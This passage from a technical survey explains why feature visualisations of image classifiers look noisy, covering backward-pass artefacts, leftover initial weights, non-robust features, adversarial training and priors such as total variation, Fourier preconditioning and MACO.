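The link from shattering to visible noise is less direct than the link from pooling. Balduzzi and colleagues analyse untrained networks and expect shattering to decrease during training. Their analysis also compares gradients at different inputs and doesn't describe how a single gradient looks. However, trained networks do show a related instability. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) reports that small perturbations of the input move the patterns in a convolutional network's attribution map. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the noise, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether the noise reflects real features of the model or just limitations of the method.

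### Changing only the backward pass

If hard switching in rectifiers and pooling hinders the search, softening it during backpropagation should give better images without changing the network. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) tried this for rectifiers in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*. They begin with a toy objective, the sum of ReLU(x_i) over all pixels, with pixel values from −1 to 1. A white image maximises it, but any pixel that starts below zero has a derivative of zero, so gradient ascent never changes it.

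Their remedy is to compute the score with ordinary rectifiers but backpropagate as if they had a small positive slope for negative inputs. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 500 steps with this modified gradient and no other constraint raised the average class logit to about 330, compared with 300 for the true gradient, so exact gradient ascent had evidently not reached the highest scores available. The modified gradient also gave images with clearer shapes and less noisy textures. However, the method can add content unrelated to the class. With a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, animal faces appeared in images for the class "poncho".

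Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften both rectifiers and max-pooling in the backward pass. A rectifier whose input is slightly below zero passes on part of the derivative, and max-pooling no longer sends the whole derivative to the largest value. They started from photographs and took ten steps towards a chosen class. The true gradient mostly added noise, while the softened version added recognisable features. When the target was "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich.

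Across three networks and five measures of attribution quality, the modified backward pass did better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in seven and inconclusively in seven. The true gradient often did better on a separate test of whether the result depends on the chosen class. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that classes share visual features, which the modified search reuses. The softened signal may therefore be cleaner partly because it is less specific to one class.

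Their method leaves convolutions unchanged, including strided ones, so any grid patterns those layers produce remain in the signal. The images still improved greatly on ResNet-50, which does most of its downsampling with strided convolutions. Hard switching therefore seems to cause much of the visible noise in that network, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rectifiers from that of max-pooling.

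In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) rescales the backward signal instead. Shu sends a photograph's own deep-layer activations back through the network, normalising each channel between stages. The only trained parameters are one scale and one offset per channel. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, similarity to the original photograph rose from 4.8 for the raw signal to 41.7 with rescaling, where 100 means identical. The backward pass thus carries a good deal of spatial structure that the raw signal obscures. Reconstructing a photograph this way is easier than class visualisation because the starting activations already describe a real photograph.

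### Noise that these layers don't explain

One of the fixes for the grid from Herdt and colleagues (2024) averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by up to one position in each direction, at every strided convolution after the first. This cut the total variation of gradients in hidden layers (the summed differences between neighbouring positions) by 13.2% for ResNet-50 and by 18.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the grid was at least as strong in the adversarially trained network. Yet adversarially trained classifiers have much cleaner input gradients than standard ones. In the same study, the attribution map that best identified important pixels came from the input layer for the adversarially trained network, but from hidden layers for the two standard ImageNet networks. A network with these strided layers can therefore still have a useful input gradient.

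A flaw in the gradient also cannot explain the static that Nguyen and colleagues found with an evolutionary search, which computed no derivatives. Experiments by Linse and colleagues also suggest that fine detail does raise the score. When they followed the true gradient, slightly blurring and rotating the image after each step reduced the logit they reached from about 300 to 100. Some of that drop may reflect a slower search, since each blur undoes part of the previous step. Strided layers and pooling explain the grids and much of the excess at high frequencies, but they don't explain why classifiers give the resulting images high scores.

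## Why classifiers respond to patterns that real images do not contain

A classifier might give a noisy image a high score because part of the network's response stayed at its random initial setting during training, as no photograph tested it. Or the network may have learned faint patterns that help it classify photographs but mean nothing to people. There is evidence for both explanations.

### Weights that training never changes

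Consider a linear classifier for two classes, with score f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ and labels y of +1 or −1. Its loss on one example is a function ℓ of y⟨w, x⟩, so the derivative with respect to the weights is a number times the training image:

∇_w ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩) = ℓ′(y⟨w, x⟩) · y · x.

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a combination of training images to w. After any number of steps,

w = w₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ,

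where w₀ is the random starting point, x₁ to xₙ are the training images, and the a's are numbers that depend on how training went.

Suppose that every training and test image is a weighted sum of a few basis pictures. The images then lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Training changes only the part of w inside this subspace, while the part at right angles to it keeps its initial random values. This leftover part doesn't affect accuracy, because its dot product with any image in the subspace is zero. But the input gradient of f is w, so gradient ascent on x adds the leftover part to the image too.

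Suppose images have 10,000 pixels but span only 100 dimensions, and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.01. The leftover part has 9,900 random components with an expected square of 0.0001 each, so its squared norm is about 0.99. If the learned part, which lies inside the subspace, has a norm of 0.5 after training, its squared norm is 0.25. The leftover part then makes up 0.99/1.24, or about 80%, of the gradient's squared norm, and it contributes the same share of the rise in score at each step. Moving a given distance along the leftover part raises the score about twice as much as moving the same distance along the learned part.

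Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the penalty's strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, 100,000 steps shrink it to 37% of its initial size. If the learned part still has a norm of 0.5, the leftover share of the squared norm falls from 80% to 35%. A model that starts with all weights at zero has no leftover part. The recognisable faces that Fredrikson and colleagues got from softmax regression, which is also linear, suggest that little initial randomness remained in that model.

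Real photographs lie close to a small subspace, though not exactly in it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 basis pictures capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, and that 216 capture 95%.

The neglected directions are probably mostly fine patterns, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. If so, training changes the weights for these patterns very slowly, and what remains of their white-noise initialisation would look like high-frequency static. This link to frequency is inferred rather than measured, and it is weaker for convolutional networks. A ResNet's first-layer kernels have only 147 weights each (7 by 7 pixels in three colours), and small patches of photographs vary at least slightly in all 147 directions, so training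 leaves no part of these kernels completely untouched.

The derivation does extend to networks with a hidden layer. Melamed and colleagues study networks of the form

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩),

with m hidden units and d input values. They train only the wᵢ, which start with a standard deviation of 1/√d. A training image changes wᵢ by a multiple of itself if unit i is on, and not at all if the unit is off. So once again, training never changes the components at right angles to the data. If ℓ of the d dimensions are at right angles to the data, and k of the m units are on for a given image, the input gradient at that image has an off-data part with a norm of at least

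√(kℓ / 2md),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For the 10,000-pixel example with half the units on, this guarantees a norm of about 0.5.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small change can flip the label, since the gradient might shrink a short distance away. Melamed and colleagues therefore also prove that a single off-data pattern, added or subtracted at a suitable strength, can flip the predicted label of any image in the subspace. This result holds when ℓ is much larger than the number of hidden units, under mild conditions on which units are on.

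Smaller initial weights and weight decay both reduce the off-data gradient. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller initial weights, attacks outside the data subspace needed larger changes to succeed, while attacks within it were almost unaffected. Their proofs assume a flat subspace and a fixed output layer, and leave curved data manifolds as an open problem.

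### Why larger images make it easier

The linear example also shows how tiny changes to the pixels can have a large effect on the score. If we raise or lower each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 at random, the contributions from the leftover weights mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.01. If we instead raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, the contributions add up, and the score rises by about 0.8.

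This advantage grows with image size. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a wide class of ReLU networks with standard initial weights, each entry of a logit's input gradient shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. The gradient's Euclidean norm therefore stays the same, but the sum of the absolute values of its entries grows as √d. That sum determines how much the logit can change if every input value may move by a fixed small amount. A 224-pixel-wide image has 49 times as many values as a 32-pixel-wide one, so the possible change is about seven times as large.

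The proof covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a network at each size. The summed gradient of the loss still grew as √d, while accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training reduced this growth, but accuracy began to fall at about the strength that eliminated the growth.

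They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. They suggest that away from the training examples, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had before training. If that is right, randomness left over from the initial weights matters even when the data don't lie exactly in a subspace. However, the size of the gradients doesn't show that their patterns come from the initial weights.

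### What the training objective leaves open

Even a perfect classifier could give high scores to unrealistic images. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. It doesn't learn p(x), the probability that such an image occurs at all. The training loss is an average over real examples, so nothing in it penalises a high score for an image that never occurs. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

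∇ₓ log p(x|y) = ∇ₓ log p(y|x) + ∇ₓ log p(x).

A search for a typical image x of class y would follow the gradient of log p(x | y), which is the sum of the gradients of log p(y | x) and log p(x). Ascent on the class probability follows only the first term, so it lacks the pull towards realistic images that the second would provide. A prior on the image substitutes for this missing term.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes. Each class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with the positive class centred on +1 and the negative class on −1. The correct probability that an input x belongs to the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). This is 88% at x = 1, the most typical value for that class, and 99.9999998% at x = 10. But in the positive class, values near 10 are about 4 × 10¹⁷ times rarer than values near 1. Choosing x to maximise the probability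 therefore leads away from typical examples, even when the classifier's probabilities are exactly correct.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains that if the data lie exactly on a manifold, every class has zero probability density off it, so the best possible classifier is undefined there. Two classifiers could therefore both be perfect on real images and disagree completely on all other inputs.

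Training doesn't fully determine the logits, even on real images. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit f_k(x). The softmax cancels it, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. But the gradient of each logit becomes ∇ₓf_k + ∇ₓg, which can look like anything, depending on g. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

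This proves that logit gradients can be meaningless, but not that ordinary training makes them so. The dependence on g also can't be the main cause of the noise, because the gradient of log p_k doesn't depend on g, and ascent on log p_k still gives noise for standard classifiers.

The problem extends beyond classifiers with a fixed set of labels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* searched for images that CLIP would match to a caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 on CLIP's similarity measure against a simple caption that fits them. The search found images that look like noise but score 0.6, even for a caption made of random letters.

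### Faint patterns that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), argues that the patterns are often real signal in the data, whereas in the explanations so far the noise has little to do with the data. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A useful feature correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change an adversary can make to each image, and non-robust if it does not.

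Suppose that every image in one class contains a faint checkerboard that raises or lowers each pixel by 0.01, and that every image in the other class contains its reverse. The pixels otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so nobody would notice the pattern. But a classifier can add the pixels that the first checkerboard raises and subtract those it lowers. Over 10,000 pixels, the total averages +100 for one class and −100 for the other, with a standard deviation of 20, so the classifier makes about three errors in ten million. Changing each pixel by 0.02 swaps one checkerboard for the other, which reverses the evidence. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours such a pattern as much as it would a visible one.

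To find out whether real datasets contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the visible content didn't match the labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a picture of a dog, and choose a different target class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change so that a standard classifier labels the picture as a cat. To a person, it still shows a dog.
3. Store the changed picture with the label "cat".
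4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The target class was either random or set by a fixed rule, such as always using the next class. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
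|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The fixed-rule result is especially strong evidence, because a network that had learned the visible content would apply the same rule to the test images and misclassify nearly all of them. The new networks must have learned something from the adversarial changes that also helps classify unaltered photographs.

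Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then required the adversarial changes to fool the attacked network while keeping the average output of four similar networks close to the original label. These four networks differed from the attacked one only in their random starting points. Training on the resulting images gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, so networks learn almost nothing about the classes from changes that fool only one network. Crawford and colleagues call such changes adversarial bugs.

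Checking whether a change to the input carries over to other networks helps to separate the two explanations of the noise. Leftover randomness differs from one random start to another, while patterns in the data are available to every network. A change that carries over is therefore likely to exploit patterns in the data. One that doesn't could exploit leftover randomness or some other quirk of a single network. Crawford and colleagues link this second kind of change to sharp irregularities in the loss and show that it is less common when the training method smooths the loss.

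Next, they measured how common bugs are among ordinary adversarial examples for a standard ResNet-50. They compared how far each change moved the other networks' average output with the usual distance between outputs for real images of the two classes. If we count a change as a bug when it moved the output by less than 5% of that distance, the share of bugs falls quickly as the attacker's limit on changes to each pixel rises:

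| Largest change per pixel | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% |

Very small changes to an image often exploit one network's quirks, while larger changes mostly exploit patterns that several networks have learned. Gradient ascent usually doesn't limit how much the image can change, so a long search probably relies heavily on shared patterns. A search that stops as soon as the network is confident may change the image only a little and rely more on quirks. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues transferred only partly between two AlexNets, which is consistent with a mixture of both.

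Bugs also rarely survive random changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training to adversarial examples. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original label. Feature visualisation often transforms the image randomly during the search. This should remove bugs more effectively than it removes non-robust features.

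To the extent that the noise reflects features the network uses, removing it hides those features. Ilyas and colleagues point this out for priors that make explanations look meaningful to people.

### The same search on adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training should weaken both leftover randomness and non-robust features. It replaces the ordinary loss with the loss after the worst small change:

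minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ, θ), y) over θ, where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For the linear classifier, the input change of length ε that most increases the loss is in the direction −yw, and it makes the loss ℓ(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖). Every component of w adds to the penalty ε‖w‖, but only components inside the data subspace can improve y⟨w, x⟩. Training on this loss therefore shrinks the leftover part of w outside that subspace, which ordinary training would never change. The faint checkerboard also stops helping the classifier, because an adversary who may change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse it.

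In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the same searches on standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with no prior on the image. In one experiment, they changed a source photograph to make its activations in the last hidden layer match those of a target photograph. With the standard network, the result often still looked like the source, even though its activations nearly matched the target's. With the adversarially trained network, the result looked like the target, including when the search started from random noise and when the target's class wasn't in the training data.

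Another experiment altered images to maximise the activation of single units in that layer. With the standard network, the resulting images looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. With the adversarially trained network, they contained recognisable features, and each unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. That feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Both networks had the same architecture, so the large difference in the images must come from what the networks learned.

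In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used class scores to generate whole images. Their 224 by 224 pixel samples show clearly recognisable objects, although the ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate. The same method turned rough sketches into realistic images of animals and filled in missing parts of photographs.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their samples with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied, was 259.0 for their samples, 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real ImageNet photographs. But their samples did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real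 ones. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce confident labels in other classifiers too, so the Inception Score probably overstates their quality.

Each search started from an image drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same pixel averages and correlations as the photographs of the class. The starting image therefore already had typical colours and a rough layout, and the search had to stay within a fixed distance of it.

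A stricter test starts from pure noise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* ran plain ascent on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers until each reached 90% confidence. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The standard classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% and gave only noise. One with 43% also gave unrecognisable images for every class. With 60%, the dog and horse were recognisable, and with 71%, the horse, dog and deer. So even strong adversarial training doesn't guarantee a recognisable image for every class. The confidence threshold may have contributed to this. Robust classifiers typically give only 60–70% confidence to real test images that they classify correctly, so the search had to find images that scored higher than most photographs.

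The experiment also measured how varied the final images were. For the standard classifier, they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 250 for the most robust classifiers and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Much of the variety for the standard classifier came from the random starting images, because the search moved only a short distance from them. This short distance also means that almost any random image lies close to one that the standard classifier confidently accepts. For the most robust classifiers, the search had to move about as far as the distance between two random images.

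For the standard classifier, the final images had a flat frequency spectrum like white noise, but they also started as white noise, so the flat spectrum doesn't show that the changes were mainly high-frequency. As robust accuracy increased, the spectrum became steeper and closer to that of natural images, without fully matching it. When Santurkar and colleagues changed photographs to increase an adversarially trained network's score for another class, the photographs gained visible features of that class. Changes that fool a classifier are therefore not always high-frequency, and the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't require high frequency.

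Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protects against both leftover randomness and real signal, so its success doesn't show how much of the noise was each. Small attacks produced fewer bugs, and manipulating patterns shared by several networks took an average change about four times as large as for a standard network (a Euclidean norm of 1.61 against 0.38).

### Off-manifold robustness

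Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the recognisable images. They call a network off-manifold robust if changes that lead away from the data manifold affect its output much less than changes in general do. They compare the average squared effect of random off-manifold noise with that of random noise in all directions:

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it at right angles to the manifold. For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ⟨∇ₓf, u⟩, so ρ equals the share of the input gradient's squared norm that points off the manifold. In the linear example, ρ is about 0.8. A network with a low ρ has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold, so a small step along it changes the image in ways that real images also vary.

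Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the rest of the objective makes it reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular. The network must remain sensitive to some changes along the manifold to tell classes apart. Off-manifold sensitivity doesn't help with this, so training can remove it without reducing accuracy on real images.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s trained in three ways: with adversarial training, with a penalty on the size of the gradient, and with random noise added to the images. An autoencoder, which compresses images and restores them, gave an estimate of the manifold's directions at each image. The results were similar for all three methods:

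- **With little or no robust training,** the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it.
- **With a moderate amount,** off-manifold sensitivity fell, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same.
- **With too much,** sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

Srinivas and colleagues also compared the networks' input gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of ∇ₓ log p(x|y), the direction that makes an image more typical of its class. The two were most similar in moderately robust networks and less similar in networks trained to be even more robust, so a more robust network doesn't always have a more recognisable gradient.

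Some realistic changes to an image, such as a different background, are irrelevant to its class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore expect a good classifier's gradient to follow only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. They added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits and found that even a standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

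*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains a classifier and uses its gradient to steer an image generator towards a chosen class. One reason the paper gives for adversarial training is that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the loss. Adversarial training constrains how the probabilities change around the training images, but it doesn't fully remove this freedom for logits. Adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every logit leaves the adversarial loss unchanged too.

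The geometric explanation is incomplete. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness in deep networks. They also measure recognisability using a diffusion model in place of the best possible classifier, because nobody can compute that classifier's gradients for real photographs.

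## Hand-designed constraints that make the images recognisable

Adversarial training gives cleaner images by changing the network, so a researcher who wants to study an existing standard classifier has to change how the input is optimised instead. Hand-designed priors do this using simple facts about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They don't need a second network that has learned what photographs look like.

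### Penalties on the image

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, combines two of the oldest priors. To find an image x that strongly activates a feature φ, Flovik maximises

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The norm penalty ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, usually measured from a mid-grey. At every step it pulls each pixel towards grey by the same proportion. This suppresses extreme pixel values, but it also weakens the strong contrasts and saturated colours of real objects. It does little against faint noise. Changing all 150,528 values of a grey image by 0.01 adds about 15 to the penalty, the same as changing just 15 values by 1. It also treats broad and fine patterns alike if they have the same energy.

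Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced to this kind of search, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ √((x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²),

where the sum runs over all positions (i, j) and all three colours. Along a row of 224 pixels, faint stripes alternating between 0.49 and 0.51 cost 223 × 0.02, or about 4.5. A single jump from black to white costs only 1, and so does a gradual change from black to white across the whole row. In this form, the penalty therefore tolerates an isolated sharp edge. But it can't tell noise from real texture, so it also flattens fur, hair and foliage. Some versions square the differences, and these do penalise sharp edges more than gradual changes.

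A third option is to blur the image slightly after every step. Blurring multiplies the amplitude of each wave pattern by a factor b, which is close to 1 for broad patterns and much smaller for fine ones. *Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to a norm penalty that grows with frequency. If the gradient adds an amount s to a pattern at every step, the pattern's amplitude settles at sb/(1 − b). That is 99s for a broad pattern with b = 0.99, but only s for a fine one with b = 0.5. Blurring removes edges along with the noise, because a sharp edge needs high frequencies. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar value, preserves edges somewhat better.

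Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that subtracting any of these penalties, λR(x), from the score has the same effect as assuming that images occur with a probability proportional to exp(−λR(x)). The penalty is thus a crude substitute for the missing term ∇ₓ log p(x). Under total variation, for example, the most probable image is a single flat colour. The image found by the search reflects both what the network responds to and what the penalty favours. Zhou and colleagues give oversmoothing under total variation as an example.

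### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Another approach is to require a high score from slightly altered copies of the image as well. The search then maximises

the average of J(τ(x)) over random transformations τ,

where J is the original objective. In practice, it draws new transformations at every step. *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding.

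A linear score ⟨w, x⟩ shows why averaging over random shifts cancels fine patterns. If the search shifts the image sideways, the gradient with respect to the original image is a copy of w shifted the other way, so averaging over shifts averages shifted copies of w. Suppose the shifts are whole numbers of pixels from −16 to 16, all equally likely. Stripes that alternate every pixel change sign with each one-pixel shift, so the copies nearly cancel and leave 1/33 of the amplitude. A pattern with one cycle across a 224-pixel image keeps about 96% of its amplitude.

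Small rotations and scalings have a similar effect away from the centre. At 100 pixels from the centre, a rotation of 5 degrees moves the image by nearly 9 pixels, and a scaling of 5% moves it by 5.

Because real networks aren't linear, random transformations remove patterns more selectively than blurring does. If a network detects fur wherever it appears, the gradient for fur moves with the image, and averaging over the transformations keeps it. Averaging mainly cancels patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixels, such as the grids that strided layers produce. It should also remove most of the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, which fool only one network. However, a unit that really does respond best to one exact position, size or angle will appear less specific than it is.

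### Fourier coordinates and the path of the search

Blurring the gradient instead of the image slows the growth of fine patterns but does not remove them once they have formed. *Feature Visualization* identifies this as preconditioning, a standard optimisation technique that changes the coordinates of a problem so that gradient steps make faster progress.

The article's own preconditioner describes the image by the strength of its wave patterns. In simplified form,

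x = Σ_f (1/f) · z_f · (wave pattern of frequency f),

and the search adjusts the coefficients z_f instead of the pixels. The factor 1/f matches the typical fall of amplitude with frequency in photographs, so a natural image has coefficients of roughly equal size. Let g_f be the derivative of the score with respect to the amplitude of pattern f in the image. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to z_f is g_f/f, so a gradient step changes z_f by ηg_f/f. The factor 1/f then applies a second time when the coefficients become an image, and the amplitude changes by

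ηg_f/f².

With plain gradient steps and equal derivatives, a pattern of frequency 50 therefore changes 2,500 times more slowly than one of frequency 1. The images in the article were optimised with Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. All coefficients then change at a similar rate, so the ratio in the image is closer to 50.

The new coordinates leave the optima unchanged, because every image still corresponds to exactly one set of coefficients and keeps the same score, and the derivative g_f/f is zero only where g_f is zero. For example, suppose the score is highest when the amplitudes of a broad pattern (frequency 1) and a fine pattern (frequency 50) both equal 1, and falls with the square of the distance from that point. Starting from zero with η = 0.1, the search brings the broad pattern within 1% of its best value after 21 steps. The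 fine pattern has covered about 8% of the distance after 1,000 steps and about 98% after 50,000. A search that stops after 1,000 steps therefore returns a smooth image, even though the best image contains both patterns at equal amplitude.

If there are several peaks, the change of coordinates can also affect which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search hadn't converged. But with all other constraints turned off, the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

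The same idea applies to colour. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. The article measures the covariance matrix Σ of the three colours in the training set, factors it as Σ = LLᵀ by Cholesky decomposition, and writes each colour as c = Lu. A gradient step in u changes c by ηΣg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient with respect to c. If each colour has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, brightness changes 28 times as fast as the balance between red and green for gradients of the same size. This suppresses garish colour noise but also slows the search towards colours that are rare in photographs.

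A different problem is that one search usually gives only one kind of image, although a unit may respond to several. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and adds a diversity term. For each image a, it computes a table G_a, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum over all positions of the product of their responses. The table records which textures occur together but not where they are. The search then also maximises

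C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b),

which is larger when the tables point in different directions. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. The pressure to differ can also add unrelated content, however, such as eyes that have nothing to do with the unit.

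### MACO: natural amplitudes, free positions

Fourier preconditioning worked well on GoogLeNet but less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The older networks LeNet and VGG didn't show this. Fel and colleagues suggest that in very deep models, high frequencies eventually appear in the image despite the scaling. This can happen because preconditioning slows the growth of fine patterns but doesn't prevent it.

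Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), excludes the excess altogether. It fixes the amplitude of every wave pattern, here called its magnitude, and searches only over the phases, which determine where the light and dark bands fall:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}), with r = the average of |F(photograph)| over a large set of photographs,

where F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ turns wave patterns back into an image, and φ is the list of phases. The search maximises the average score over random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and added noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. It takes 256 steps and has half as many values to adjust as an ordinary Fourier search. It also has no penalty strength λ to tune.

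Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase because experiments on human vision have found that phase matters more than magnitude for recognising objects. Random phases with natural magnitudes give only the clouds that Simoncelli and Olshausen described, so any edges and objects in the optimised image must come from optimising the phases.

The fixed spectrum also causes the method's main distortion, because all classes get the same magnitudes, whether they show grass or a smooth balloon. An ImageNet average would suit the FaceScrub network badly, since amplitude falls faster with frequency in photographs of faces. MACO also can't leave a large plain background, because the magnitudes require a fixed amount of detail. Fel and colleagues average the size of the input gradients over all steps and make the areas with the smallest averages transparent, which hides the parts of the image that the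 search barely used.

They compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using two transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and ResNetV2. The first measure in the table is the distance to the nearest real image of the class, based on the network's internal activations. Lower is better for this measure and for the Fréchet Inception Distance. The last measure is the share of images that other classifiers assigned to the intended class.

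| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to real images | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Recognised by six other classifiers (range) | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| | Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

MACO did better on every measure, though its advantage in Fréchet Inception Distance was small for ResNetV2. In a further test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed parts of each method:

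| Version | Distance to real images | Fréchet Inception Distance | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 572 | 211.0 | 5.1 |
| MACO without crops, noise or transparency | 707 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 259.0 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without random transformations, the fixed spectrum gave only a slightly better distance than the Fourier method and a worse Fréchet Inception Distance. Much of MACO's success therefore depends on combining the spectrum with crops and noise. For both methods, adding the transformations made the images more natural but their logits much lower.

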